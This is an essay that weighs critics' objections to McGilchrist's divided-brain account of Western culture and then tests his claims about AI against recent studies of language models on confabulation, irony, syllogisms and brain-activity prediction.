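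In *A tale of two hemispheres*, an admiring review in a journal for family doctors, James Willis (2010) replied that Grayling had missed the point, because McGilchrist wants balance. McGilchrist himself has said that the right hemisphere's world would be "very balanced", since the right hemisphere is more aware of needing the left than the left is of needing the right. Grayling disagreed in a short commentary printed with the review, writing that the book's general drift is that the right hemisphere offers more and better.

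McGilchrist's reply also makes it difficult to use history as evidence against his favorable view of the right hemisphere. He attributes fundamentalism, for example, to left-hemisphere thinking. If the good parts of religion come from the right hemisphere and the bad parts from the left, no amount of religious cruelty could count as evidence against the theory.

Owen Flanagan, a philosopher at Duke University, was harsher in New Scientist, calling the book's caution about pop theories of the brain a pretence. McGilchrist described this as the only truly negative review out of about fifty. The writer Kenan Malik (2013), in *Divided Brain Divided World*, took up Flanagan's complaint and accused McGilchrist of cherry-picking his data. He also thought McGilchrist had told only half the story of modern culture, because modern culture also celebrates intuition, myth and the organic.

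But Malik's main question would remain even if McGilchrist were right about both the brain and the culture. If people today do prefer information to knowledge and parts to wholes, anyone could try to change that without knowing which hemisphere does what. The brain would matter only if the hemispheres were somehow causing these preferences, and Malik couldn't see how they could unless each was an agent in its own right.

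McGilchrist replied at length, and Malik published the exchange on his blog as *Split Brain, Split Views*. McGilchrist explained that "the left hemisphere likes" is short for "a human being relying on his left hemisphere alone likes". Malik answered that the thesis then loses much of its force. He has a point, because a stroke patient may have to rely on one hemisphere, but Calvin and the average bureaucrat both count as people with two working hemispheres.

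The two men couldn't even agree on what the book claims. On page 3 McGilchrist describes "a sort of power struggle" between the hemispheres and says that it accounts for much of life in the West today. On page 242 he calls the need to resolve the unstable relationship between them "one of the factors", along with economics, society and chance. Malik relied on the first passage and McGilchrist on the second. (McGilchrist also couldn't find where he had called the left hemisphere narcissistic, until Malik gave him the page number.)

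In a review of the book on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson disputes one of McGilchrist's explanations for the drift towards the left hemisphere, which is that this hemisphere controls speech and so can argue its own case. Hanson objects that it has always controlled speech, so this can't explain a change. He suggests that people once had to watch for surprises in a dangerous natural world, but now live in safer places that they understand well enough to calculate. On this view, relying more on narrow attention is a sensible response to civilisation, not a usurpation by the left hemisphere.

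McGilchrist's "hall of mirrors" idea avoids part of the objection. A constant bias can have a growing effect if each generation builds surroundings that strengthen it, much as a constant interest rate makes a debt grow. But this process alone would produce a steady drift, and McGilchrist's history includes swings back toward the right hemisphere, such as the Renaissance. Something else must explain the swings, and it might also explain the drift.

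Hanson also counted more than sixty contrasts that the book maps onto the two hemispheres. To him, about a dozen seemed to follow from the difference between narrow and broad attention. The others include curves versus lines and melancholy versus happiness. With so many contrasts to choose from, a historian could find something left-hemispheric in almost any period.

McGilchrist also cites experiments in which East Asians and Westerners perceive and classify things differently, and concludes that East Asians draw on both hemispheres more evenly. But these differences are evidence about hemispheres only if you already accept which habits belong to which side.

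Arnold, one of the 2019 commentators, objected that lateralization can't explain something like the rise of Calvinism. "Of course not," McGilchrist replied in *A response to commentators*. He said that many paths led to the Reformation, but that people who understand the hemispheres can recognise in it the pattern of a culture disregarding some of what the right hemisphere might have helped it see. He compared this to travel, where people have many reasons for going to Iceland rather than Indonesia but can't choose the climate once they arrive.

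This answer leaves little of the causal claim. If economics, politics and chance decide when a culture takes up the left hemisphere's outlook, the hemispheres don't explain why it happened in sixteenth-century Europe or give any reason to expect it to continue. They may limit what any culture can be like, but people everywhere have much the same brains, and so much the same limits. McGilchrist is left with a possible resemblance between certain periods and what he thinks the left hemisphere would produce. To test it, somebody would have to define a poor match in advance, then assess the periods without knowing which were supposed to fit.

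McGilchrist seems prepared to accept that the thesis may be only a metaphor. In the book's final paragraph he writes of the divided brain that "if it turns out to be 'just' a metaphor, I will be content." Malik did not object to the thesis as a metaphor. But if it is only a metaphor, the evidence from chicks and stroke patients does not support McGilchrist's history of the West, and he has to persuade people of it as any other cultural critic would.

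## Whether current AI fits his description of the left hemisphere

Spezio's criticism of the Boyle Lecture also covered AI. He wrote that McGilchrist's account leaves out pretraining, post-training and the methods developers use while a model is running, and that it describes "machines" whose features "match no architecture in current research or deployment." He also objected to using Latin to settle what intelligence is, when psychologists have spent decades defining and measuring it. Two replies appeared with the essay, one by Fraser Watts, but neither addressed the point about AI.

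### How a language model uses context

To build a large language model, developers collect a vast amount of text and split it into tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. It then computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, a program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that control the calculation) to make that token a little more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) examines OLMo-2 7B, a fairly small model with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. The main stage of that model's pretraining covered about 4 trillion tokens.

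Training adjusts such a model's parameters to make its predictions more accurate, and nobody writes the rules of grammar into it. In post-training, developers adjust it further, using examples of good answers, people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. They can also let the finished model write out intermediate steps before it answers, look things up, or run programs.

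Older systems gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same numbers beside a river as on a high street. In a current model, the numbers depend on the surrounding text. One test Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used has sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if the last word were "small", "it" would refer to the suitcase. When the model processes the last word, each layer takes the vectors updated by the previous layer, calculates how much weight to give every earlier token, and mixes information from those tokens into the last word's vector. If somebody then asks which thing was too large, the model can draw on the whole sentence.

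Engineers call this calculation "attention", but McGilchrist uses the word to mean the way a living creature is disposed toward the world. We would learn nothing about hemispheres by calling the calculation broad because it covers all the earlier text, or narrow because it gives some tokens far more weight than others.

So a language model does literally manipulate tokens, but it does not ignore context if context means the surrounding text. McGilchrist also counts the situation, the people and their history as context, and a model has only as much of these as somebody has put into words, pictures or other data. Spezio's charge is a fair objection to the idea that AI follows procedures somebody gave it, but a weaker one to McGilchrist's point about re-presentation, which applies to anything that learns from records.

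Whether McGilchrist's description of AI as a closed system is accurate depends on the set-up. A model with fixed parameters and no tools can't check its answer against anything outside the conversation. A model that can run a program gets outside feedback if the program crashes, because the crash is a real event, though a small one. McGilchrist could rightly say that a web page, by contrast, is only another map of the world.

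### Confabulation

Language models sometimes invent facts or references and present them fluently. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" is a better word for this than "hallucination", since the model isn't having false perceptions. They compare the model to the left hemisphere after damage to the right, and suggest that a person who checks its output plays the right hemisphere's part.

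Smith and colleagues offer an analogy without data, and they cite a chapter of McGilchrist's *The Matter with Things* for their description of the unchecked left hemisphere, so they don't provide independent support for him. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) repeat the suggestion about hemispheres in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, but they cite Smith and colleagues for it, so it also traces back to McGilchrist.

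De Boer and colleagues think language models behave like patients who confabulate, because both fill gaps with something coherent, but they consider the mechanisms fundamentally different. Doctors mostly see confabulation in people with severe memory loss, such as patients with dementia, whereas a language model has no memories of past events to lose. Healthy people, whose hemispheres both work, also fill gaps. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both people and models may answer two, although it was Noah who took them.

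Another difference is that McGilchrist's patients keep insisting that a paralysed limb is fine, while a language model may change its answer from one attempt to the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets may give the right answer once and a wrong one the next time. A common explanation for this behaviour, repeated in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, is that training rewards a fluent answer more than an admission of ignorance. If that's right, the cause is a choice of reward, which developers can change.

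Error rates also vary too much with the task to suggest a fixed character. For Whisper, a system that transcribes speech, de Boer and colleagues cite rates of severe error from roughly 1 per cent in controlled settings to 80 per cent in some real-world uses. McGilchrist is still right that a false answer can sound exactly like a true one, which is what worries users most.

### Metaphor, irony and jokes

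If AI resembles the left hemisphere as McGilchrist describes it, it should take people literally. Weaker models often do, but *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models came closer to people's readings of indirect remarks. This fits earlier evidence that smaller models tend to fall back on the literal meaning.

The best models are now very good at this. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese about remarks such as "The kitchen is a bit warm", which may be a request to open a window. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest of the eight, got 98 per cent of the short English metaphors right. The researchers also used dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and compared the models with ten native speakers:

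| Task in English dialogue | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising irony | 95% | 85% |
| Working out what a speaker implies | 87% | 79% |
| Choosing the original punchline | 78% | 66% |

The model got these scores with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Most of the other models did worse than people.

One result does support McGilchrist. The models' errors were literal readings more often than people's errors were. On irony in Chinese dialogue, literal readings made up 76 per cent of the models' errors and 15 per cent of people's. But Cao and colleagues pooled the errors of all eight models, and Gemini made few of them, so the result mostly reflects the weaker models.

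Multiple choice also makes a test easier, since a model only has to recognise the right meaning. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the wrong options harder to dismiss. They collected sly and playful comments from Chinese social media and wrote 4,735 questions about them with the help of eight models. On questions that other models had drafted, the eight averaged 69 per cent. People scored 91 per cent on a sample of the questions. Without the preceding conversation, the models averaged 30 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so they were clearly using context.

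The models often made mistakes that did not come from taking words literally. An advertisement for a religious visa kept stressing how much money applicants needed, and a commenter changed one word of a Buddhist saying to write "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across". GPT explained this as a serious moral criticism of the advertisement, but Hong and colleagues thought the commenter was mainly amused. GPT had noticed the wordplay but misjudged the tone, which is a failure of social understanding but not the literal-mindedness that McGilchrist's comparison predicts.

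Some evidence also suggests that models reach right answers by shortcuts. Sanchez-Bayona (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, found that scores depended more on features such as shared words and sentence length than on whether a passage contained a metaphor. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o did worse than people on irony until the prompt included a theory of how speakers imply things, and then it matched them. McGilchrist would probably welcome this result, since someone first had to make the implicit explicit for the model.

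Still, a gap that shrinks or disappears in better models is poor evidence that AI is literal by nature. Patients with left-hemisphere damage struggle with metaphors too, which also weakens the comparison between AI and the left hemisphere.

### Logic against belief

In the porcupine experiment, the patient followed the premises to a false conclusion when relying on her left hemisphere, but rejected the premises when relying on her right. If AI works like the left hemisphere, it should follow the premises too.

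Many models don't reliably judge an argument's logic separately from the truth of its conclusion. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked ten models whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed logically. Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61 per cent of the valid arguments with a false one. The researchers also calculated the average difference between a model's internal numbers when it judged arguments valid and when it judged them invalid, then did the same for statements it judged true and false. The two differences pointed in similar directions, and adding the difference for truth to a model's internal numbers could change its verdict on validity.

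When the researchers let Qwen2.5-32B reason step by step, it accepted 93 per cent of the valid arguments with false conclusions. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) found a similar range across 14 models. Twelve did better when logic agreed with common sense, one by 47 percentage points, but the difference was under 2 points for the four most accurate models.

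Neither team was testing the hemisphere hypothesis, and the comparison with the porcupine isn't theirs. The comparison is also loose, because the researchers told the models to judge logic, while the patient had to answer a question about an animal. The stronger models give the answer McGilchrist attributes to the left hemisphere, and the weaker ones lean toward the right hemisphere's. The weaker models were bad at following the instructions, so it would be odd to conclude from their answers that they are more in touch with experience.

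Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the best models struggle to judge what is plausible, which would support McGilchrist's view, but they never asked the models about plausibility. They took the models' answers about logic and marked them again using a key for believability. Logic and believability agreed on 51 per cent of the problems, so a model that got every logic question right would have scored 51 per cent on believability. The best models scored about 52 per cent.

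### Which hemisphere the models predict

A more direct approach is to compare models with brains. In *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) used brain scans of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. They gave the same text to 28 language models and fitted equations that predicted activity in each small part of the brain from a model's internal numbers. They then tested the equations on a part of the story they had held back. The smallest models predicted activity in the two hemispheres about equally well. Larger models predicted both better, but the predictions improved more for the left.

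That finding does little to support McGilchrist, whose theory is about how each hemisphere does things rather than which things it does. In their 2026 study, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier followed models through training. The left hemisphere's advantage appeared after OLMo-2 had been trained on about 10 billion tokens, around when it began to produce well-formed sentences. The advantage tracked the model's grasp of grammar, not its progress in arithmetic, reasoning or knowledge of the world. Most people's brains depend more on the left hemisphere for language, so this is a difference in what the hemispheres do.

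The pattern also varies by brain region. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) reports that two regions matched the models better on the left and two others better on the right.

A model can predict a brain's activity without working like a brain. The listener and the model receive the same story, so almost anything that keeps track of the words will predict some of the activity. In the 2024 study, even random numbers did so to some extent, as long as each word always got the same ones. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used stricter tests that compared real models with controls such as random numbers or a model's own data shifted in time. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predict brain activity in Mandarin,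 English and French, but concluded that this reveals less about shared computation than researchers had thought.

### Known procedures

McGilchrist grants that AI is fast at "known procedures" but denies that this takes intelligence. Weaker models are surprisingly bad at such procedures. Checking a syllogism is one of the best-known, since the premises come in a small number of forms and a student can test each one with a diagram. The best models that Poddar and colleagues tested got more than 99 per cent right, but five of the 14 got less than 70 per cent, and the worst got 52 per cent, about the same as guessing.

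Models also don't learn the known procedures first. OLMo-2 learned grammar earlier in its training than school mathematics. Nobody has a procedure for getting a joke, either. Some of the comments that Hong and colleagues collected depended on a label somebody had invented in the same conversation. The researchers searched a large public collection of training text for the comments and concluded that memorisation alone was unlikely to explain the models' scores. The models may have seen similar jokes, but their scores are still hard to reconcile with McGilchrist's picture of a left hemisphere that "deals only with what it already knows".

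McGilchrist could answer that the machine is still following known procedures, since a computer only does arithmetic. But then any discovery a computer could make would count as the result of a known procedure, and the phrase would no longer describe a limit on what AI can do.

His better reply is that logic is a formal domain, where a program can check each step of a proof without any knowledge of life outside it. He'd expect the left hemisphere to do well there. It's also possible to solve a problem without understanding it. A pupil can learn to divide fractions by flipping the second one and multiplying, and get every answer right without knowing why the rule works.

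But the point about formal domains doesn't cover jokes. A teacher who wanted to know whether the pupil understood the rule would ask them to explain it, or to spot where somebody else had misused it. Most teachers would be satisfied if the pupil could. McGilchrist needs a reason why the same evidence shouldn't count for a machine.

### Values

His claim that AI sees values only from the outside is harder to test. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe earlier work that found a pattern for harmfulness in a model's internal numbers. When researchers shifted the numbers toward that pattern, the model interpreted harmless instructions as harmful. So a model can have something like a label for harm, but that doesn't show that it cares about harm.

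An example from Hong and colleagues comes closer to what McGilchrist means. Commenting on a news story about a person with Down syndrome who had become a lawyer, someone sneered at "the age of grand correctness" and joked that a celebrity would collapse on reading it. DeepSeek took the comment as praise for the lawyer's achievement. Hong and colleagues describe misreading a cruel remark as a kind one as a common failure.

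McGilchrist might say that the model had learned what people ought to say about disability but had no feel for contempt. But a naive person could make the same mistake, and we wouldn't conclude that they had no right hemisphere. A model that identified every insult correctly might still have no concern for people. McGilchrist would say that it had merely learned which words people find hurtful, and its answers alone couldn't prove him wrong.

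### Understanding without a body

That problem applies to his whole case that understanding needs a living body. In the Boyle Lecture he adds that understanding also needs imagination, which he says lets us enter into reality, whereas fantasy takes us away from it. By this standard, a model could explain every joke in *The Big Bang Theory* without understanding any of them.

Some of this is plausible. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can diagnose one, explain the pain and treat it, but the patient still knows something the doctor doesn't. Still, it would be strange to say the doctor doesn't understand kidney stones. McGilchrist could reply that the doctor has a body and has felt other pains, while a language model has felt none. The question then is how much understanding depends on having felt anything, which can't be settled by a higher score on a test of irony.

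If understanding is an ability, then AI's failures, such as invented references and missed jokes, and its successes, such as correct readings and sound reasoning, are all evidence of whether it understands. If understanding requires a living body, AI lacks it however well or badly it performs. McGilchrist treats AI's literalness and its reliance on known procedures as signs that it doesn't understand, so he can't disregard the same tests when a model passes them. He could instead rely only on AI's lack of a living body, but then he'd need an argument that only living things can understand.
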